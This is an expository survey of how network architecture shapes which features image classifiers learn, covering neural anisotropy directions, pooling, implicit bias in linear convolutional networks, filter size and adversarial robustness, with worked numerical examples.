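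## Can a large network miss a feature that a linear classifier finds?

Nobody has a full list of the useful features in natural images, so experiments on CIFAR-10 cannot show exactly which ones a network has missed. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by building datasets in which one known pattern determines the label. Logistic regression, which uses one weighted sum of the pixels, found the pattern easily. Several well-known convolutional networks, with thousands of times as many weights, matched the training labels almost perfectly but did badly on new images.

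### One pattern hidden in noise

A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space, written as a vector v of length 1, is itself a pattern of light and dark pixels. The inner product ⟨v, x⟩ measures how strongly the pattern appears in an image x. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated each example as

x = ε · y · v + w

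The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ε sets the strength of the pattern. The last term, w, is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v and no component along v. So ⟨v, x⟩ equals εy, and its sign gives the label without error.

In the main test, ε was 1 and σ was 3. The noise in a typical image has a length of about 96 (3 × √1,023), while the pattern has a length of 1. Under the 2019 definitions, ⟨v, x⟩/ε has a usefulness of 1, the highest possible. But an attacker who can add a perturbation slightly longer than 1, about 1% of the length of the image, can make its usefulness negative, so it is a useful non-robust feature against this attacker.

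The researchers used Fourier basis patterns for v, which are regular stripes of different widths and angles. The finer the stripes, the higher the frequency. For each of several hundred patterns, they generated 10,000 training and 10,000 test images and trained four convolutional networks: VGG-11, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and LeNet, a small network from the 1990s.

Logistic regression generalised perfectly for every pattern at every noise level that the researchers tried. VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 also generalised for every pattern when there was no noise, but their test accuracy dropped as the noise grew. With noise, these three networks still reached nearly 100% training accuracy on every dataset, but they generalised for only some of the patterns, and DenseNet-121 for only a few. LeNet did not reach that training accuracy on every dataset, and it failed to generalise for a few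 patterns even without noise.

The linear classifier finds the feature because it has too few weights to match the labels through accidental patterns in the noise. If it has to satisfy ⟨a, x⟩ = y for all 10,000 training images, it has 10,000 equations in 1,024 unknown weights, and the only solution is a = v/ε. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and can match the labels through such patterns, so its training accuracy can be high even if it misses the feature.

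Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, which shrink the image partway through a network, and enlarged the final layers to fit. This increased the networks' capacity, yet their test accuracy improved and became about equal across the patterns.

More data also helped. With a large enough training set, ResNet-18 generalised perfectly for every direction of v, because accidental patterns in the noise weaken as examples accumulate. ResNet-18 can therefore express and learn the directions it misses at 10,000 examples, but it needs many more examples for them than for other directions. Logistic regression needs no more than 10,000 for any direction.

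### How pooling loses a pattern

A pooling layer replaces each small block of values with a single value, such as their average. Average pooling amounts to a blur followed by subsampling, which keeps, for example, only every second value.

Subsampling a row of pixels by two turns both a uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and a striped one (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 1), so any noise in the uniform pattern mixes with the striped one. This is called aliasing. Blurring first removes the stripes, because the average of 1 and −1 is 0. If v is the striped pattern, average pooling in blocks of two removes the label from the image, and no later layer can recover it. The rounding layer in the two-coordinate example did the same to x₂.

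Most patterns lie somewhere between these extremes. For pooling applied directly to the input, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier of the pooled image has an accuracy of

1 − Q( √2 · ε · γ / (2σ) )

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The value of γ depends on the pattern. It is larger when the blur preserves more of the pattern's frequency, and smaller when the blur preserves more of the other frequencies that subsampling maps to the same frequency.

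If ε is twice σ, the expression inside Q is about 1.41γ. The best accuracy is then 1 − Q(2.83), or about 99.8%, for a pattern with γ = 2, and 1 − Q(0.28), or about 61%, for one with γ = 0.2. At the noise level of the main test, where ε is a third of σ, the best accuracies for these patterns would be 68% and 52%.

These figures are upper limits for a network that pools first. Real networks have convolutional layers before most of their pooling, and a convolution can filter out the competing frequencies before aliasing mixes them with the pattern's own. If the blur lets through some of the pattern's frequency, the network can still recover the label, but it has to learn the right filter during training.

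### How pooling slows learning

To see how hard that filter is to find, the researchers studied a linear model with the same parts. It multiplies each frequency of the input by an adjustable gain, which stands in for the convolutional layers. It then applies a fixed blur, the folding and a final weighted sum. In this model, every frequency can in principle give the same accuracy, because the gains can amplify the useful frequency by as much as the blur weakens it and set all the others to zero.

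The frequencies differ in the shape of the loss around the random starting weights. The loss curves along each gain in proportion to the square of m, the blur's response at that frequency. Gradient descent must take steps small enough not to overshoot where the loss curves most, and steps of that size make little progress where it curves gently. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues summarise this in a ratio for the useful frequency ℓ:

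ζ(ℓ) = ε² · m(ℓ)² / (σ² · largest value of m²)

If ζ is much larger than 1, gradient descent learns the useful frequency quickly. If ζ is around 1 or below, the strongly curved noise directions make the weights oscillate, and learning is slow. When ε is twice σ, a frequency that the blur leaves unchanged has ζ = 4, while one that the blur weakens to a tenth has ζ = 0.04.

The raw coordinate x₂ in the running example was slow to learn for a similar reason. There the data made the feature small, whereas here a fixed layer of the network does, so another architecture could learn the same data faster. (Gradient descent can also lead purely linear networks of different designs to different solutions without any pooling.)

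A large network can miss a feature that it learns slowly because it can first match the training labels using noise in the directions that it learns quickly. The loss is then close to zero, which leaves hardly any gradient to build up a response to v. The researchers offer this as a plausible explanation. They also measured learning speed directly, with σ reduced to 0.5 so that the noise was weak, and found that the networks still needed far more training steps to learn some patterns than others.

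### Finding the preferred directions before training

The Fourier patterns were a convenient choice, and there is no reason to expect them to match the directions that suit a given network. Testing random patterns does not reveal those directions either. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks scored about the same on most random patterns, presumably because each one mixes easy and hard directions.

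They therefore proposed a shortcut that requires neither training nor data. Take an untrained network with random weights and compute the gradient g of its output with respect to the input pixels. This gradient shows how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Repeat this for many random draws of the weights and average the results into a matrix:

G = average of g · gᵀ

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀGv is the average squared slope of the output along v. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the value of vᵀGv along it. The eigenvectors, sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest, are the architecture's "neural anisotropy directions", where anisotropy means that behaviour depends on direction. The network should learn most easily along the first few, which are called the preferred directions.

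Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The input has three pixels. A filter with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, slides over them, and a pooling layer averages the two results:

f(x) = ½ · ( θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃ )

The gradient of the output with respect to the input is ½(θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂). Averaging its outer product with itself over random weights gives a matrix G whose eigenvectors are (1, 2, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1), with eigenvalues in the ratio 3 to 1 to 0. Along (1, −1, 1) the output changes by ½(θ₁ − θ₁ − θ₂ + θ₂), which is zero for any choice of weights. If the label depends only on the input's component along this direction, the network can never learn it, although a linear classifier with three free weights would learn it quickly.

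In large networks the eigenvalues are usually small instead of exactly zero, so one has to argue that a small eigenvalue makes learning hard. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give two arguments. First, when vᵀGv is small, few random settings of the weights produce a steep slope along v, because by Markov's inequality the probability that the squared slope exceeds η is at most vᵀGv/η. Second, an upper bound on how fast training can change the network's response to v depends on vᵀGv. Since both arguments rely on upper bounds, they can show that a direction is hard to learn, but not that a direction with a large eigenvalue is easy.

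An experiment provides better support. The researchers regenerated the noisy datasets, taking v from each network's own list. Test accuracy fell steadily from the first directions to the last, which it had not done with frequency. It fell earliest and most sharply for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the two networks in the comparison that do best on ordinary photographs.

The method predicts that a model without pooling or a similar structure has no preference among directions. For logistic regression and for a fully connected network with one hidden layer, G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so every direction has the same eigenvalue. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units, each receiving all the outputs of the previous layer, generalised perfectly in every direction tested. Movahedi and colleagues later stated the same property for deeper fully connected networks,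 and for convolutional networks without pooling or skip connections like those around a ResNet's blocks. This agrees with the earlier observation that accuracy evens out when the pooling layers are removed.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes the preferred directions as typically low-frequency and traces the idea to experiments that reversed the frequencies of images. This description is only roughly right, because the directions for DenseNet-121 do not run in order from low frequencies to high, and each one for ResNet-18 combines many separate frequencies. For unexplained reasons, calculating the directions with exact gradients did not give Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues meaningful results, so they had to estimate the slopes from very large changes to each pixel.

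### Planted signals and reversed images

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 tested whether the preferred directions also matter for photographs. In the first, the researchers planted a signal in every training image by replacing the image's content along a chosen direction with +0.05 or −0.05, depending on its class. One direction can separate two classes, so ten classes need five directions. They drew these from two neighbouring directions in ResNet-18's list, applied in the three colour channels.

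A linear classifier could use the planted signal to separate the training classes perfectly, wherever the signal was on the list. The test images did not contain the signal, so a network that relied on it alone would fail on them, while one that had learned real features would do well.

ResNet-18 had low accuracy on the test images when the signal lay along the first directions on the list, but did almost as well as with no signal when it lay along the last ones. The signal's size and agreement with the labels were the same in both cases. This is direct evidence against Ilyas and colleagues' assumption that usefulness alone determines whether a classifier relies on a feature. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a network learns features in the order of the list and stops once it can separate the training data. A network that learned a signal near the top would then stop before learning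 any features below it.

The other experiment kept the labels and the content of the images and changed only their representation. The researchers expressed each training and test image as a combination of the network's directions and reversed the order of the coefficients, so the content along the first direction moved to the last, and so on. Reversing the order again restores the original image exactly, so no information is lost. A linear classifier could fit the reversed images just as well by reversing the order of its weights.

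The convolutional networks again reached about 0% training error, but their test accuracy was much lower than on normal CIFAR-10. This shows that their success on photographs depends on a match between the architecture and how the data are represented. It is weaker evidence for the exact order of the list, because reversing the coefficients can also disturb the relations between neighbouring pixels that convolutional filters use. Comparing the results with those on images rotated at random in the 1,024-dimensional space would help separate the two effects.

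These results come from a narrow range of conditions. The training labels were free of errors, so some classifier could always separate the classes, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left open what happens when none can. They did little tuning and present their accuracies as comparisons between directions, not as the best each network can reach. They found preferred directions only in convolutional networks.

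### A hard image task instead of an easy pattern

In the noisy datasets, a network that misses v has nothing to learn except noise. In *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) used data in which networks could learn from the colour image instead. They divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and added a fourth channel to the three colour channels of every image. The new channel contained noise and a pattern v that matched the label perfectly. They then tested the trained networks with one source of information removed at a time.

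A fully connected network always relied on the added pattern. LeNet and ResNet-18 relied on it only when v was among their first directions. When v came late in the list, both networks used the photographs instead, although this gave lower test accuracy and required a much more complicated function. They tended to use either the pattern or the photographs, not both.

The point on the list at which a network switches depends on the noise level as well as its architecture. The researchers chose a noise level for each network that would make the switch clear, with σ at 3 for ResNet-18 and 1 for LeNet. Comparing ResNet-18 with the fully connected network is more informative, because both had the same noise level and the fully connected network never switched.

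A simpler version of the experiment used two channels, each with its own pattern in noise, with one pattern twice as strong as the other. ResNet-18 often relied entirely on the pattern that came earlier in its list. LeNet sometimes did so even when the earlier pattern was weaker. The fully connected network used both channels and relied somewhat more on the stronger pattern, whichever directions the researchers chose.

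### Curved boundaries and vision transformers

All the planted patterns so far separate the classes with a flat boundary. Movahedi and colleagues tested a curved one by placing the two classes on two circles, one inside the other, in a plane within a high-dimensional space. They filled the remaining dimensions with noise. A wide enough fully connected network with a single hidden layer can learn the boundary in any plane. ResNet-18 seldom generalised when the plane was random. It succeeded when both axes of the plane were preferred directions, and failed when the researchers replaced one of them with a direction low on the list.

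They also explained why a property of the untrained network should still matter after training has started. Let S be the covariance matrix of the training images, which records how much the images vary in each direction. Early in training, they argue, the matrix G changes approximately in proportion to

G · S · G

In a fully connected network, G is a multiple of the identity, so the change depends only on the data. A network with pooling applies G to the data twice. If G is close to zero along v, the change along v is smaller still, even if the images vary a lot in that direction. Movahedi and colleagues proved this for a wide convolutional network with one linear hidden layer and average pooling. For realistic networks it is a conjecture, supported by measurements of G during training.

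One of those networks was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. The researchers gave CIFAR-10 images new labels that depended only on the image's position along one chosen direction. They trained LeNet, ResNet-18 and the transformer to 100% training accuracy. In all three, test accuracy was lower for directions further down the list, and it fell sooner when the rule linking position to label was more complicated.

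For that experiment they ranked the directions by GSG, which depends on the images as well as on the architecture. To isolate the architecture's influence, they repeated the experiment with synthetic data that varied about equally in every direction. The fully connected network did equally well in every direction. LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer still did better in directions with larger eigenvalues of G, so the effect is not confined to convolutional networks.

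To address the lack of tuning in the 2020 study, the researchers also varied ResNet-18's learning rate from 0.001 to 1. The smallest rate gave worse results overall, but the network generalised better in the preferred directions at every rate. LeNet showed the same pattern when trained on about 50,000 examples, as many as it had weights. The effect therefore does not require a network far larger than its training set, although enough data removed it for ResNet-18 in the 2020 test.

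The measured effect is modest on ordinary image labels. Movahedi and colleagues scored each CIFAR-10 training image by how much of it lay in directions with large eigenvalues, then removed the lowest-scoring images. If those images contribute less to learning, removing them should harm performance less than removing the same number at random.

| Network | 30% removed: at random | 30% removed: lowest scores | 90% removed: at random | 90% removed: lowest scores |
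|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 61.7% | 62.5% | 45.1% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 77.0% | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| Vision transformer | 57.5% | 58.4% | 35.6% | 36.2% |

The differences in test accuracy are consistent but never exceed about two percentage points. The score does not reflect whether an image's content in the preferred directions helps to predict its class, so it may understate the effect. The networks were small by current standards, with a few million weights, and the researchers left out the usual normalisation layers in the experiments on photographs.

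### The reverse order in image generators

The newest extension is to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, computed a similar matrix for these models. Because the output is itself an image, they averaged the products of the untrained network's outputs instead of its gradients. They then trained models on 16 by 16 images that varied along a single direction, and measured how closely the generated images matched the true distribution.

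The order was the opposite of that for classifiers, with the best results in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Floros and colleagues explain this with a linear model trained on small random batches of data. Near the solution, the random fluctuations in its training steps are larger in directions with larger eigenvalues, so the weights settle less precisely there. They caution that the two settings are not directly comparable and leave the contrast for further work. Still, the result means that a large eigenvalue is not a general sign that a network learns a direction well.

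Floros and colleagues compared a convolutional design, the U-Net, with a diffusion transformer. The transformer also had preferred directions, but with a looser structure. They proved that the number of distinct eigenvalues for such a transformer is at most the number of patches it cuts the image into. A 16 by 16 image has 256 directions, but only 64 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, or 16 patches of 4 by 4. Many directions therefore share an eigenvalue, and the method predicts no preference among those that do.

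They also tried the reversed images on real data with the U-Net, rotating handwritten digits, faces and CIFAR-10 images so that most of their variation lay in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. The rotation loses no information, yet the distribution of generated images came closer to the real one on all three datasets. Without the rotation, many of the generated digit images contained no digit. They did not run this test on the transformer, which they trained only on synthetic data.

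## How can two networks that can represent the same functions learn different ones?

Architecture can affect what a network learns even without pooling layers that blur or mix the patterns in an image. Two networks that can represent exactly the same functions and fit the same training data perfectly may still learn different functions, because many functions fit the data and gradient descent can reach a different one in each network. This tendency of training to favour some solutions over others, without any explicit term for it in the loss, is called implicit bias.

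### Two linear networks

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* for networks without activation functions, in which every layer computes only weighted sums. The output of such a network is a single weighted sum of the pixels, ⟨β, x⟩, no matter how many layers it has, so the list of weights β fully describes the function it computes.

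One of the two networks is fully connected and the other is convolutional. In the convolutional network, each layer except the last slides a filter over its input, wrapping around at the edges, and the last layer computes a weighted sum. The filters are "full-width", meaning as wide as the image. Both networks can produce any β.

The training data in the theorems are linearly separable, so some β classifies every example correctly. The loss adds up exp(−y⟨β, x⟩) over the examples. It can always fall further if β grows, so the weights never settle, but the direction of β does. To pick out one β in that direction, one can require y⟨β, x⟩ to be at least 1 for every training example, a condition known as a margin of 1. Among all the β that meet it, gradient descent heads towards the direction of

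- the β with the smallest Σ βᵢ², in a fully connected network of any depth
- the β with the smallest Σ |β̂ₖ|, in a convolutional network with two layers

β̂ₖ are the Fourier coefficients of β. Any row of pixels is a sum of regular waves, and each coefficient measures how much of one wave the row contains. The fully connected network learns the shortest weight vector that separates the data, as plain logistic regression does. The convolutional network instead favours a small sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This usually means many coefficients are zero, so the network tends to learn a β made of only a few waves.

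Suppose the only training input is the four-pixel image (3, 1, 3, 1), with label +1. It contains two waves, a constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and an alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Their coefficients are 4 and 2 when each pattern is scaled to unit length.

The shortest β with ⟨β, x⟩ = 1 points in the same direction as the image, so the fully connected network learns (0.15, 0.05, 0.15, 0.05). This vector has Fourier coefficients of 0.2 for the constant pattern and 0.1 for the alternating one, which sum to 0.3. The convolutional network minimises this sum instead of the vector's length. The constant pattern is twice as strong in the image as the alternating one, so a unit of weight on it raises the output twice as much. The convolutional network therefore uses only the constant pattern, with a coefficient of 0.25, and learns (0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125).

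Both networks output exactly 1 on the training image, but on the new input (1, −1, 1, −1) the fully connected network outputs 0.2 and the convolutional one outputs 0. Only the fully connected network has learned the alternating feature. If that feature also predicts the label on new images, the convolutional network has failed to learn a useful feature that it could easily have represented.

### Why the architecture changes the answer

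Gunasekar and colleagues trace the difference to how each architecture constructs β from its weights. In both networks, gradient descent tends towards the weights with the smallest sum of squares for a given margin. But the sum of squares needed to construct a given β differs between the architectures.

In a two-layer fully connected network, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is twice the length of β. In the convolutional network, each Fourier coefficient of β is the product of one coefficient from the filter and one from the last layer. If that product is c, the sum of the two squared factors is smallest when both have size √|c|, which gives 2|c|. Summing over the waves gives a minimum of 2 Σ |β̂ₖ|. In the four-pixel example, the minimum for the equal weights is 0.5 in either network, while the minimum for the unequal weights is about 0.45 in the fully connected network and 0.6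 in the convolutional one.

The example also shows how gradient descent reaches this solution. The gradient for each factor of a product is proportional to the other factor, so a wave's coefficient grows faster the larger it already is. If all the factors start at the same small positive value, the constant pattern's coefficient in β grows 10,000-fold in the time that the alternating pattern's coefficient grows 100-fold, because the constant pattern is twice as strong in the image. In a fully connected network that starts from very small weights, β instead grows along the image as a whole, so the two coefficients stay in the ratio 2 to 1.

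This separation can be slow when the coefficients start large. If both start at 0.0001, one is 100 times the other by the time the larger reaches 1. If both start at 1, the ratio is only 10 when the larger reaches 100. So after a realistic amount of training, a convolutional network with large starting weights may still use the alternating pattern. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) plots the paths of fully connected and convolutional linear networks that start from the same β, at several scales. The paths diverge because of the architecture alone.

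Depth doesn't change the result for the fully connected network, but it does for the convolutional one. With L layers, the penalty becomes the sum of |β̂ₖ|^(2/L), which favours fewer waves even more strongly. For three or more layers, though, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training reaches a stationary point of this penalty, which need not be its minimum. In the four-pixel example, the weights (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) are such a point, so the theorem allows a three-layer network to learn only the alternating pattern, not the constant one.

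All these results assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights settle into a direction. They also cover only networks with a single output.

### What this means for attacks

The shortest β gives the largest margin against an attacker who is limited by Euclidean length. This attacker needs a perturbation of length 4.5 to bring the fully connected network's output on the training image down to zero, and one of length 4 for the convolutional network. The order reverses if the limit applies to each Fourier coefficient separately. The attacker then has to change each coefficient by 3.3 for the fully connected network and by 4 for the convolutional one. Adding only the alternating pattern, in any amount, does not change the convolutional network's output. Neither network is more robust in general. The thesis *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) similarly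 concludes that, in linear networks, the optimiser, the architecture and the regulariser all substantially affect robustness without any adversarial training.

Adversarial training has an implicit bias too. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies logistic regression against an attacker who can shift every pixel by a fixed amount. Gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest margin under attack, and the paper proves a faster rate of convergence than earlier work did.

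With shifts of up to 0.5 in the four-pixel example, this direction gives weights of about (0.19, 0.04, 0.19, 0.04). The output on the alternating pattern rises from 0.2 to 0.31, so adversarial training makes this classifier rely on the pattern more. A convolutional network that still favoured a small Fourier sum would learn four equal weights of 0.17 and still not use the pattern. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found that the implicit bias of adversarial training can significantly affect robustness, through either the optimisation algorithm or the architecture.

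### From full-width to small filters

Practical convolutional networks use filters much smaller than the image, often 3 by 3 pixels. Gunasekar and colleagues expected this to change the bias but left the details open. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) works out the smallest weight norm needed to represent β in two-layer networks with smaller filters.

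A filter of width 1 only multiplies the whole image by a number. The cost is then proportional to the length of β, so the network has the same bias as a fully connected one. For a filter of width 2 on an image of D pixels, the cost is

2√D · √( lowest value of Σ |β̂ₖ|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/D)) over all α between −1 and 1 )

The number α depends on the balance between the filter's two weights. If they are equal, the filter averages neighbouring pixels, α is close to 1, and the network can represent low frequencies with smaller weights. If they have opposite signs, the filter takes differences, α is close to −1, and the network can represent high frequencies with smaller weights. A full-width filter can amplify one frequency and suppress its neighbours, but a two-weight filter can only shift the balance smoothly across the whole spectrum, towards either low or high frequencies.

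The data determine whether the width-2 network favours coarse or fine patterns. On the image (3, 1, 3, 1), where neighbouring pixels have the same sign, it learns the coarse pattern (0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). On (3, −1, 3, −1), where the signs alternate, it learns the fine pattern (0.125, −0.125, 0.125, −0.125).

### High-frequency perturbations in trained networks

Adversarial perturbations for ordinary image classifiers tend to contain a lot of fine, high-frequency detail. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) attribute this partly to small filters. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with one or three hidden layers, with and without activation functions. They attacked each network and computed the Fourier spectrum of the perturbations.

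Full-width convolutional networks had sparser spectra than fully connected ones, as the linear theory predicts, even with activation functions. Networks with small filters had much more energy at high frequencies. The researchers also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels (the full width) on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights fell as the filters grew, especially in deeper networks.

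In a "locally connected" network, each unit also receives only a small patch of the image, but each position has its own weights instead of sharing one filter. When trained, these networks had less high-frequency energy, particularly the deep ones. The effect therefore depends on sharing weights across positions as well as on using small patches.

Vision transformers, which have almost no convolutions, also had lower-frequency perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained them with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels to about 80% test accuracy, and compared them with a ResNet-18 that they stopped training at about the same accuracy. The perturbations for all the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet, though smaller patches gave higher frequencies. A transformer's first layer is a kind of convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch.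 Giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further.

The architecture changed which perturbations worked, but all the networks, including the transformers, remained vulnerable. The standard attack succeeded on between 99.7% and 100% of images for every architecture.

A second experiment tested more directly which features the networks learn. The researchers added a faint signal for each class, confined to a band of low, medium or high frequencies, to both the training and test images. A network that uses the signal should score far above the 35% to 41% that these linear networks reach on unaltered images.

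| Linear network with three hidden layers | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolutional | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small-filter convolutional | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

This is close to the 2019 suggestion that only certain architectures learn some features. The high-frequency signal was equally useful to all four networks, and a single weighted sum of pixels per class could have used it, but only the network with small filters used it fully. However, the networks trained for a limited time, often about 40 passes through the data, and the researchers tuned only the learning rate. The other three networks might have learned the signal eventually, so the table may show differences in how fast the networks learn more than in what they finally learn.

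*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, extended the comparison to five datasets. Small filters were again associated with higher frequencies, but the abstract's claim that this holds "independently of the training dataset" is too strong. The paper makes an exception for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain little useful high-frequency information for a network to learn, and the 2020 version found no difference between architectures on MNIST.

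The proposed explanation is the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis. A filter that covers only a few pixels can't be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so some of its energy must be at high frequencies. Most of the content of photographs is at low frequencies, and a wide filter can be confined to those.

This explains why small filters let high frequencies through, but not why the trained network uses them, since later layers can still cancel them. A width-1 filter spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, yet in Jagadeesan and colleagues' analysis, a two-layer linear network built on it has the same bias as a fully connected one. At least in that simple network, the trend towards higher frequencies in smaller filters must therefore break down somewhere below the 3-pixel filters that Ortega Caro and colleagues tested. Their experiments are better evidence for the trend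 than the theory behind them is.

### The order in which a very wide network learns

The results on linear networks describe where training ends. For very wide networks with activation functions, another theory also describes the order in which features appear along the way. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are to a network:

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨gradient of the output at x, gradient of the output at x′⟩

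Both gradients are with respect to the weights. If Θ(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. In the limit of infinite width, and with small training steps, the kernel Θ stays fixed throughout training. It then depends on the architecture and not on the particular starting weights.

For a training set of n examples, the kernel gives an n by n matrix of similarities. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs over the training examples, and its eigenvalue λ sets how fast the network learns that pattern. With the squared-error loss, the fraction learned by time t is

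1 − exp(−λt)

in suitable units of time. At t = 1, the network has learned more than 99.99% of a pattern with λ = 10, but only 9.5% of one with λ = 0.1. Two architectures with different kernels can therefore learn the same patterns in a different order, and if training stops early, they will have learned different ones.

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used this to split a trained network's output into a sum of features, one for each eigenvector. They measured how accurately each feature alone classified new images, with and without an adversarial attack. They tested several fully connected and convolutional kernels on MNIST and on the cars and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.

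The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some corresponded to visible properties, such as the image's main colour or horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and looked like noise. A wide network would therefore learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, which would explain why robustness can fall during ordinary training while accuracy rises. Keeping only the robust features did not produce a good robust classifier.

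Tsilivis and Kempe also computed adversarial examples from the kernel alone, without any trained weights. On wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, these examples were about as effective as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and reduced accuracy to 0%. For such networks, the architecture and training data are enough to predict their adversarial weaknesses.

Tsilivis and Kempe describe the features as "surprisingly consistent across architectures", which seems to count against a large role for architecture, but the theory leaves out one way in which architectures differ. For a two-layer linear convolutional network with many filters and no pooling, the kernel is proportional to ⟨x, x′⟩, as it is for a fully connected linear network. In the kernel limit, both would learn (0.15, 0.05, 0.15, 0.05) from the four-pixel image. The convolutional network prefers few waves because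 its coefficients amplify one another as the weights change, and in this limit the weights barely move. The agreement between architectures therefore doesn't show that networks of ordinary width, whose kernels change a great deal during training, learn equally similar features. The comparison also rests largely on pictures of the first few features for fairly simple models.

### Changing only the activation function

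An even smaller change to a network can determine whether it learns robust or non-robust features. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) studies data in which each of two classes consists of several subclasses. For example, the class "even digits" contains zeros, twos, fours and so on. The data has K subclasses in total, whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each input is a centre plus a little noise. The labels give only the class, not the subclass.

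The networks have one hidden layer. The usual activation function is the ReLU, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Min and Vidal replaced it with a "polynomial ReLU". For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by

cos(x, w)^(p − 1)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weight vector w. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens the response to inputs that point away from w.

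They conjectured that gradient descent from small starting weights leads to two different classifiers. With the ordinary ReLU, each unit learns the average of the subclass centres in one class. With p of 3 or a little more, each unit learns a single centre. Both classifiers are accurate on unaltered inputs. However, the one based on averages fails under attacks of length about 1/√K, while the other withstands attacks of length up to about 0.71.

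Suppose there are K = 100 subclasses, 50 in each class, and the input is at the centre of one positive subclass. The attacker subtracts 0.01 of each positive centre and adds 0.01 of each negative centre, a perturbation of total length 0.1. The averaging classifier in effect adds up all 100 small changes, so its score drops from 1 to 0, and any larger attack of this kind changes the answer. The other classifier, with p = 3, cubes each component separately. Its score is 0.99³ − 50 × 0.01³, or about 0.97, so the attack has hardly any effect.

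The difference arises in the first phase of training, when the weight vectors are still short and mostly change direction. Each training example that activates a unit pulls the unit's weights towards itself (or away, if it belongs to the other class), with a strength proportional to cos(x, w)^(p − 1). Suppose a unit's cosines with two centres of its own class are 0.6 and 0.3, a ratio of 2 to 1. With p = 1, both centres pull equally hard, which evens out the ratio and moves the unit towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are also in a ratio of 2 to 1, so the ratio of the cosines stays the same. With p = 3, the nearer centre pulls four times as hard, so the unit turns towards it.

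Later papers proved both halves of the conjecture under slightly different conditions. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved that ReLU networks learn the averages when only the first layer is trained and the input has far more dimensions than there are subclasses. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the other half for any p above 2, mainly with the squared-error loss. It also showed that no classifier can withstand attacks of length 0.71 on these data, because that is half the distance between two centres. The polynomial network comes close to the best possible result without adversarial training.

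The ordinary ReLU network fails even though it can represent a robust solution. If each unit has a threshold that makes it respond only to inputs near one centre, a two-layer ReLU network can be robust to attacks of a fixed size, however many subclasses there are. Li and colleagues trained the thresholds along with the weights, but gradient descent left them close to zero. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already proved a similar result for nearly perpendicular training examples, whatever the starting weights, as long as the loss goes to zero.

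Other changes to the architecture don't necessarily help. In one experiment with 20 subclasses, Min and Vidal also tried a deeper ReLU network, a network with the smooth tanh activation, and a linear classifier. None of these was robust, while the polynomial network with p = 3 was nearly optimal.

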